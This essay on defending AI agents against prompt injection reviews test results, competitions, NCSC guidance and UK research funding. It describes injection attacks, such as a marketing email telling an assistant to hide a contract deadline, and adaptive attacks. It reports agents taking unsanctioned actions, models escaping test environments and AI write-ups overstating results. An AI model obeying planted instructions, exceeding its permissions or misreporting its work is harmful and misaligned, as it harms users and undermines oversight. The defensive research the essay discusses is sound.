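In *SecOPD* (2026), researchers trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, to resist injection and compared it with the best earlier training method. Narisetty and colleagues retested Progent, which checks every use of a tool against rules allowing only what the task needs. Both teams used AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks whose planted instructions stay the same from test to test, and adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs or adjusts to get past a particular defence.

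| Defence | Attack | Success rate without it | Success rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecOPD* training | Adaptive | 94.0% (earlier method) | 9.0% |
| *SecOPD* training | Fixed set | 5.5% (earlier method) | 4.7% |
| Progent, its developers' test | Fixed set | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Progent, retest | Fixed set | 25.8% | 4.2% |
| Progent, retest | Adaptive | – | 2.6% |

The two training methods look almost equally good against the fixed set of attacks, but the earlier one is nearly useless under adaptive attack. The two tests used different tasks, so the comparison isn't exact, but Narisetty and colleagues cite another team who broke the same earlier method 96 per cent of the time. That team attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and got through most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. A low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks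 is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop somebody who has studied it.

A fall from 94 to 9 per cent is real progress, but about one attack in 11 still succeeds, and the figures cover only one method of attack. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) describes groups of AI agents that share notes as they search for effective wording, and reports that the wording they find still works on frontier models.

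Progent's figures are encouraging because the adaptive attack did no better than the fixed one. But Narisetty and colleagues wrote a single attack template by hand and tried it on a small, weak model. They say a stronger, automatically optimised attack remains untested.

CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, goes further by tracking where each piece of information came from and checking this before the agent acts. In its developers' test, the protected agent completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo tasks under attack, against 84 per cent for an unprotected one, and no injection of the kind it was built to stop succeeded. It used nearly three times as many tokens. Many companies would accept the extra token use for an assistant that can make payments, but probably not for one that sorts newsletters.

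Either system might still have let the merchant's words into the manager's summary. A checking program can recognise an attempt to send money or delete a message, but the summary is only text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more harmful case, in which a marketing email tells an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A rule could stop the assistant from marking the message, but a rule that detects the omission would be much harder to write, and the user might still miss the deadline.

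Ordinary code can check text when programmers can specify what to look for. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defensive set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks on a model whose instructions contained secrets. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held used ordinary code to check each answer before the user received it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. That is a strong result for protecting a known password, but the same kind of check would not catch an answer that omits a deadline, because there is no forbidden word to search for.

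David C recommended that when a model processes information from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. He took this rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. After reading the merchant's email, the assistant should be able to do only what the manager would let the merchant do. This is good advice for an email assistant, but an agent that guards a network would lose its own privileges as soon as it read a stranger's request.

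### What a success rate leaves out

The largest tests of prompt injection have been public competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an early one, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts and successfully attacked all 22 models. Dziemian and colleagues later ran a competition with AISI and several AI companies, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. An attack normally counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. Every model was again vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

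About 3 per cent of attempts succeeded in each competition, but the tasks and rules differed too much for the similar rates to show that nothing had improved. Dziemian and colleagues also found only a weak link between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attacks, so a company that buys a more capable model shouldn't assume it is safer.

They describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents were within a single turn, since participants saw the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for. But the rates average over attempts by skilled and unskilled people, so a better attacker can succeed more often. Narisetty and colleagues quote figures from Anthropic in which an automated attacker broke the same Claude Opus 4.5 on 4.7 per cent of first attempts in a coding environment.

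With repeated attempts, the attacker's success rate rose to 33.6 per cent within ten attempts and 63.0 per cent within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, the rates would have been about 38 and 99 per cent. The gap suggests that attacks succeed quickly in some situations and almost never in others. It matters to a buyer which kind of situation the agent will face, and an average success rate doesn't show that.

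A model's resistance to attack can vary greatly with the setting. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it worked through a graphical interface with extended reasoning, 17.8 per cent of attacks succeeded at the first attempt and 78.6 per cent by the 200th. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1 per cent.

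Newer models resist prompt injection better. Anthropic reported that, in tests of Claude Opus 5 as an agent, resistance to prompt injection had improved more than anything else since its predecessor. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8.

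Zero failures in 129 scenarios is a good result, but "solved" is too strong. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of those that will arise in use, a model with a true failure rate of 2.3 per cent would pass all 129 about one time in 20.

Kate acknowledged "clear scientific limitations with testing" when she spoke to Powell. She said it was unrealistic to test every capability or vulnerability of an AI system the way people test traditional software. She concluded that designers should contain the effects of a failure, whether accidental or deliberate, instead of relying on tests to rule one out.

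Incidents in summer 2026 made containment more urgent. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AI agents under evaluation in July took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs, though AISI found no real-world harm as a result. OpenAI and Anthropic also reported incidents.

### The NCSC's advice

Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said on 4 August that detecting an incident after it happened would not be enough, as reported in UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour*. He wanted strong safeguards from the outset, real-time oversight and plans for the unexpected.

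The NCSC already had guidelines for developing AI systems securely, which cover supply chains, access to models and the protection of sensitive data. It had also helped shape ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard that sets baseline security requirements for AI. In May 2026 it joined its Five Eyes partners in writing *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published by Australia's cyber security agency (ASD's ACSC). The agencies suggested that organisations consider alternatives to agentic AI for repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value.

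In its summary of that guidance, the NCSC warned about agents with excessively broad access and about actions that happen faster than people can review them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The technology news site DIGIT quoted the summary as saying that an agent is not ready for deployment if its owner cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. Taken literally, "understand" would rule out almost every agent, since nobody can fully explain why a language model did what it did. The NCSC presumably meant a lower but still demanding standard, that the owner should be able to tell what the agent has done and what it could do next.

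On 20 August the NCSC issued interim advice on agentic AI while it finishes formal guidance. According to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026), the NCSC says organisations should decide how much autonomy a task needs and should not rely solely on safeguards built into the model. Riskier agents should run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, with network connections blocked unless explicitly allowed. Each agent should have its own identity and, where possible, short-lived passwords or keys. A named person should be responsible for each agent, and staff should be able to stop it immediately.

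This advice fits the test results well, because most of it would still help if the model followed a stranger's instructions. Its weakness is that it relies on people being present. The brewery wanted an agent for the night because nobody is there then, so a stop button would be of little use. The NCSC also warned that an agent might discover flaws in the controls around it, so the sandbox needs testing and patching like any other software.

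### What researchers were asked in 2024

Containing failures is a way to cope with a model that nobody fully understands. Two years before the AI chapter, the Alan Turing Institute's *Defence & Security Grand Challenge* (2024) called for research to understand such models. The call, part of a programme that works closely with government agencies, offered UK universities and research institutes £50,000 to £200,000 for each project of three to six months. It sought projects led by theorists and preferred mathematical results to experimental ones. It also encouraged teams to report dead ends, which researchers seldom publish.

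The Alan Turing Institute asked whether a model passes through more and less secure regions as its parameters change during training, a process known as training dynamics. It also asked whether developers could detect the secure regions or even aim for them. A good answer would let developers deal with a weakness before training ends.

In the call, the institute asked whether anyone could guarantee that a model resists inversion attacks, and which features of the model's structure would allow such a guarantee. For the brewery, that would mean a proof that no series of queries could recover the village pub's spending. The institute also asked how to stop attackers from reconstructing training examples from the parameters alone. Such attacks worked on simpler models in 2024, but the institute thought they were improving rapidly. It also wanted to know how much data an attacker would have to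 control to poison a model, and whether developers could remove the effects after training.

The later tests of prompt injection measure how a model responds to an input x. They reveal little about how the parameters θ developed or what they retain, so they don't settle any of these questions. They do help answer another question in the call, whether weaknesses would persist in later, more capable models. Prompt injection has persisted, though attacks on the best models now succeed less often.

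The Alan Turing Institute also asked how much a set of tests can establish about a model's general behaviour. The 12 broken defences provide part of the answer, since their developers had learned very little from good results on a fixed list of attacks. Kate's remarks about testing suggest that the NCSC still saw no complete answer in 2026. The institute also asked whether test results would still hold after someone modified the model. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can alter after testing.

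## Who will do the research, and whether it can keep pace

The Alan Turing Institute offered grants with its questions in 2024, but a researcher who picks a question from a problem book usually has to find funding elsewhere. They then need the right models and data before they can publish anything. The models keep improving in the meantime, so a good answer could arrive too late to use.

The NCSC relies on outsiders for much of this work. Its Sociotechnical Security Group called partnerships with universities, industry and other parts of government a "crucial extension to our capability".

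Suppose a doctoral student wants to find out how a buyer can use a supplier's tests to predict how often an AI agent will obey planted instructions once someone is trying to fool it. The brewery's manager would have wanted this information before buying an agent.

### Finding a funder

The student's university may be an Academic Centre of Excellence in Cyber Security Research. The NCSC awards this title for five years at a time, jointly with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder of university research. Imperial College London has held it since 2012, according to Alifandi's *Imperial sets out cyber security research priorities*. The NCSC's call for applications, *Academic Centres of Excellence in Cyber Security Research* (2023), lists recognition, a higher profile and easier collaboration as benefits, but no grant. Applicants had to show that they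 already had a sustained research income.

The same call contains the clearest link between the problem book and what universities do. Each applicant had to list ten completed doctoral theses, each contributing directly to a subject in CyBOK's survey of the field, the problem book, or both. But almost any decent thesis on cyber security fits somewhere in CyBOK, so a university could meet the criterion without using the problem book. If the NCSC dropped CyBOK from the criterion, the problem book would have real influence, but universities would have less reason to support work that the NCSC hadn't thought of.

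The NCSC and EPSRC also support four research institutes, which cover software verification, secure hardware, connected industrial systems, and people and technology together. The institutes mostly connect researchers with one another, though the one for industrial systems also offers fellowships, according to Imperial College London. Security On Screen's *Software security role for University of Surrey* reports that the NCSC paid £1.25m for the university to host VeTSS, the verification institute, for three years.

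Larger grants come from EPSRC. In 2023 it was due to announce the results of a £7.5m call for projects aligned with the four institutes, according to WiredGov's *NCSC announces new joint directors for software security research institute*. In what appears to be the same call, UKRI, EPSRC's parent body, planned to fund at least eight projects, which would average no more than about £940,000 each. UKRI wanted work that served a mission or a user, and expected applicants to bring partners. A problem book helps applicants show that their work serves a user, because they can name the user and quote its reason for wanting an answer. VeTSS congratulated three winning projects, whose partners included Google and Meta.

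None of the four institutes has AI as its main subject, but the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) does. The government launched this partnership in November 2024 with £8.22m, which it hoped would attract more money from industry. The University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership* describes a first group of ten doctoral students across five departments. According to LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth*, the Alan Turing Institute arranges research in other universities, Queen's University Belfast works with companies on AI-based security, and the innovation company Plexal brings in industry.

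LASR listed no doctoral places in March 2026, although it looks like the natural place for the student. It did have calls on particular subjects, including one on the security of AI agents that was open for under six weeks, from 21 January to 1 March. Plexal runs an eight-week programme on AI supply chains, sponsored by Cisco, for small companies with a product to test.

AISI does most of its work in-house but also gives grants. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reports that AISI's Challenge Fund had £5m for awards of up to £200,000. That is enough for at least 25 projects. In *Our Research Agenda*, AISI proposes to compare how well less skilled people complete hacking tasks with AI and with only the internet. This comparison would fill the biggest gap in the evidence about attackers.

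### What ministers announced in October 2026

The government announced two sets of measures in the month the AI chapter appeared. The measures announced on 12 October were mostly operational and legal. Ministers extended the use of frontier AI to search government systems for weaknesses, after two pilots that, according to the Cabinet Office, helped find and fix over 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. They also said they would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and look at how organisations could report near misses involving AI. The measure closest to research was support for AI verification, or checking developers' claims about how they built and tested a system. Ministers promised details in the coming months.

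Some of this could still help researchers. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that a central monitoring service had cut the time government takes to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). Researchers could learn a good deal from how it did that. A register of near misses would also give them real cases to study, if the government let them see it.

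HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, includes £60m for the Cyber Shield and £70m for a new National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre. These make up the £130m for AI cyber defence reported in Stan's *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package* (2026). AISI gets a further £120m. By the day of the Budget, 28 October, Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) put the total for AI safety and British technology firms at more than £700m.

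The table sets the new money beside the older research funds.

| Scheme | Amount | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| NERV Centre | £70m | Finding vulnerabilities in infrastructure and the economy |
| Cyber Shield, without its challenge fund | £35m | Building national defences |
| Cyber Shield challenge fund | £25m | Product development by British companies |
| AISI, additional money | £120m | Testing, research and technical standards |
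| LASR, initial money | £8.22m | University research and work with companies |
| EPSRC call | £7.5m | University projects |
| AISI Challenge Fund | £5m | Grants to outside researchers |
| VeTSS hosting award | £1.25m | Running one institute for three years |

The last four rows add up to about £22m, roughly a sixth of the £130m, though they cover different periods and don't include everything Britain spends on such research. Very little of the £130m is clearly for research. The NERV Centre will run tools, and the challenge fund is for companies. Some of AISI's £120m will certainly pay for research, but HM Treasury did not say how much, or whether any would reach universities. The NCSC is also getting an AI Cyber Security Centre of Excellence in Manchester. Stan reported that it will train government specialists, so it appears not to be one of the academic centres, despite the similar name.

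HM Treasury did not tie any of these sums to the problem book. Finding flaws in a water company's systems this year is a good use of public money, but setting aside one per cent of the £130m for questions in the AI chapter would be a cheap way to find out whether researchers take them up. That would be £1.3m, slightly more than the NCSC paid to run a research institute for three years.

### Getting access to models and data

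A student who finds a grant still needs a model to test, and paying to use one is often affordable. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, a hundred successful attacks on AISI's hardest range would come to $16,800. Running or retraining a large model yourself is much more expensive. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* page gives this as the reason many researchers outside industry can't do advanced safety work. The center, an American non-profit, offers them free use of 80 specialised processors.

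Permission to use a model can be harder to get than money. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reported that in late June 2026 a US export-control directive was keeping Anthropic's Fable 5 from the public, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol only to "trusted partners". The Trump administration had also blocked testing bodies outside the US from using such models. AISI had resumed its tests by 12 October, according to Muncaster. If a government institute can lose access, a student shouldn't plan three years of work around one closed model. The model's safeguards may also block a student who does have access, because testing ways to hijack an agent looks a lot like a real attack.

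An open-weight model is probably the better choice for this project, even though the best ones are some months behind the best closed models. The student can keep a copy that no company can change or withdraw, and other researchers can repeat the work on the same model. The main drawback is that the brewery's supplier may use a closed model that behaves differently, so the student would have to check at least a sample of the results on closed models.

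The government could also bargain with AI companies for access to their models. HM Treasury announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would support its new AI biosecurity laboratory with up to £200m in credits for using their models. Even £2m in credits would help university cyber security departments a great deal.

The student also needs data, ideally logs from working networks that have been attacked. Companies have good reasons to refuse to share these logs, which contain customers' details and show where the defences are weak. EPSRC's preference for projects with partners helps, although a partner that supplies data may want a say in what the student publishes. AISI could share its cyber ranges instead, but developers might then train models on them, which would make a high score weaker evidence of a model's ability.

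### Publishing the results

Doctoral students have to share their work, and the most useful finding in this area might be a reliable way to fool AI agents. Researchers usually wait for a patch before publishing a software flaw, but a student who waited for a complete fix to prompt injection might never publish.

The student could instead publish the testing method and success rates, and give the wording of the attacks only to developers. Readers would be less able to check the results, and a determined attacker with an AI agent might rediscover the wording anyway. It still seems a reasonable compromise, because it gives the buyer the rates and the developer the wording, which is mainly what each needs.

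Government researchers face tighter limits on what they can publish. AISI says it can't publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives because the work is sensitive. This is understandable for a body that studies how to break into networks. But a student could spend a year finding out something AISI already knows, and nobody outside AISI can easily tell how often this happens.

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which has 420 signatories, calls for organisations to report to an international body whenever a model escapes its test environment, and for the reports to become public eventually. It argues that researchers need this information to learn from mistakes. How useful the reports are will depend heavily on how soon they are published. After two years, the model will be obsolete, though the badly configured sandbox that let it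 out may still be a common mistake.

A finding can become advice quickly. AISI and the NCSC followed AISI's research on agents' progress in realistic attacks with their joint post for defenders. The NCSC's rule about lowering a model's privileges came from an online discussion. The student therefore shouldn't wait for the thesis to share a finding, because a short note to the person at the NCSC who asked the question may do more good than a journal article a year later.

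### What a three-year project can answer

Suppose that AI's hacking ability doubles every five months, roughly the rate that two teams have measured, throughout a three-year doctorate. There would be 36 ÷ 5 = 7.2 doublings, so ability would grow by a factor of

2^7.2 ≈ 150.

This is an illustration rather than a forecast. The result depends heavily on the doubling time, and would be about 23 with AISI's older estimate of eight months. Extending the original calculation to ten years, the far end of the problem book's horizon, gives nearly 17 million, which is not credible.

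On AISI's time-horizon measure, if models could manage one-hour tasks when the student started, they would manage 150-hour tasks by the end, or nearly four weeks of full-time work. Suppose the student starts out studying a defence that works because breaking it takes an expert 100 hours. On these assumptions, models would manage 100-hour tasks after about 33 months, while the student was writing up.

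Results about particular models would go out of date fastest, along with answers to most questions of the form "can AI do this yet?", because the answer may change before the student finishes the research.

Questions about how to test should stay relevant much longer. The student could measure how far suppliers' tests understate a determined attacker's success, and whether the gap shrinks with each generation of models. Rapid progress would help, since three years might provide half a dozen generations to compare, though the student would have to design new attacks for each model.

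Some questions about how to limit what an agent can do would also stay relevant. If an agent's account has no permission to change the firewall, a cleverly worded email can't give it that permission, however capable the model is. But a more capable model might find a flaw in the software that enforces the permissions. It would therefore be more useful to ask which controls still hold when the agent is a better hacker than the people who built those controls, and this question becomes more important as models improve.

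So far, questions about people have changed more slowly than models have. A company that takes three months to approve a firewall change today won't approve one 150 times faster in 2029 just because the models have improved. But it might hand the decision to an AI agent, and then a study of how managers approve changes would be mostly of historical interest.

A researcher could test a question by imagining an answer published in 2030 and asking whether the NCSC could still act on it. "This agent obeyed one planted instruction in 10,000" would fail that test, while an answer that would pass is "Suppliers' tests understate the risk about tenfold, and newer models haven't changed this."

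Questions that fail can still be worth asking if someone answers them quickly. At the same five-month doubling time, ability would grow by about 30 per cent during Plexal's eight-week programme, and by between 1.5 and 2.3 times during one of the Alan Turing Institute's three-to-six-month projects. It would make sense to fund short projects on current models and keep doctorates for questions about methods, controls and people. If the student first had to wait a year for a grant, ability would grow nearly 800-fold by the end of the project, rather than 150-fold.

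### Using AI to speed up the research

The student will also have AI, which can make a large difference without doing everything. Suppose 24 of the 36 months are spent on work that AI makes ten times faster, such as writing code and running experiments, and the other 12 on waiting for data, getting approval and persuading people to take part. The project would then take 2.4 + 12 = 14.4 months, and attackers' ability would grow about sevenfold instead of 150-fold. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 12 months and ability would grow fivefold. Once AI has sped up the work this much, a funder could help more by cutting the delays than by buying a faster model.

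AI companies already report large gains. Anthropic says people make a single-digit percentage of the decisions about research direction, and at OpenAI, models' text output per researcher more than doubled with GPT-5.6, according to The Decoder. The OpenAI figure measures how much researchers use the model, not how much they discover. AISI's *Technical primer*, from 30 November 2026, describes a larger role for people, who still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Both accounts could be right if the few decisions people make are the important ones.

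*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could make a discovery by themselves. Epoch chose a training technique in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The models had to invent something that improved performance as much, and they ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, achieving 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent.

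This is good evidence that those models could not replace a strong research team in machine learning, but weaker evidence about doctoral work in general. Epoch AI compared the models with a single technique that had succeeded, and most human researchers who set out to invent a better training technique would presumably fail too. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but still did not fully match it.

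Other tests gave broadly similar results. Prime Intellect, an AI company, found that none of its research agents produced a fundamentally new method, and that the winning ingredients resembled ones already in the literature. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) reports that an AI system wrote a paper that passed the first round of peer review at a conference workshop. But the workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, so this shows competence more than originality.

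The student's project may not need much originality. It needs thousands of attacks on a series of models, and a record of which attacks worked. AI should be very good at this, because it is easy to check whether an attack made the agent do the forbidden thing. Whether the tests resemble what a brewery will face is harder to check, so the student's judgement will probably matter for longer on that question.

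The student would also have to check what the AI reported. In Epoch AI's experiment, the models' write-ups overstated their results. A false claim that an agent is safe could do real damage if it reached official guidance. Checking takes time, as open-source maintainers have found.

AI also speeds up the developers whose models the student is trying to understand. AISI warned that faster development could outpace efforts to measure what models can do and make them safe. If AI sped up both the student and the developers equally, the student would be no closer to keeping up. Developers get the newest models first and have far more computing power, so they will probably gain more from AI than a university department will.
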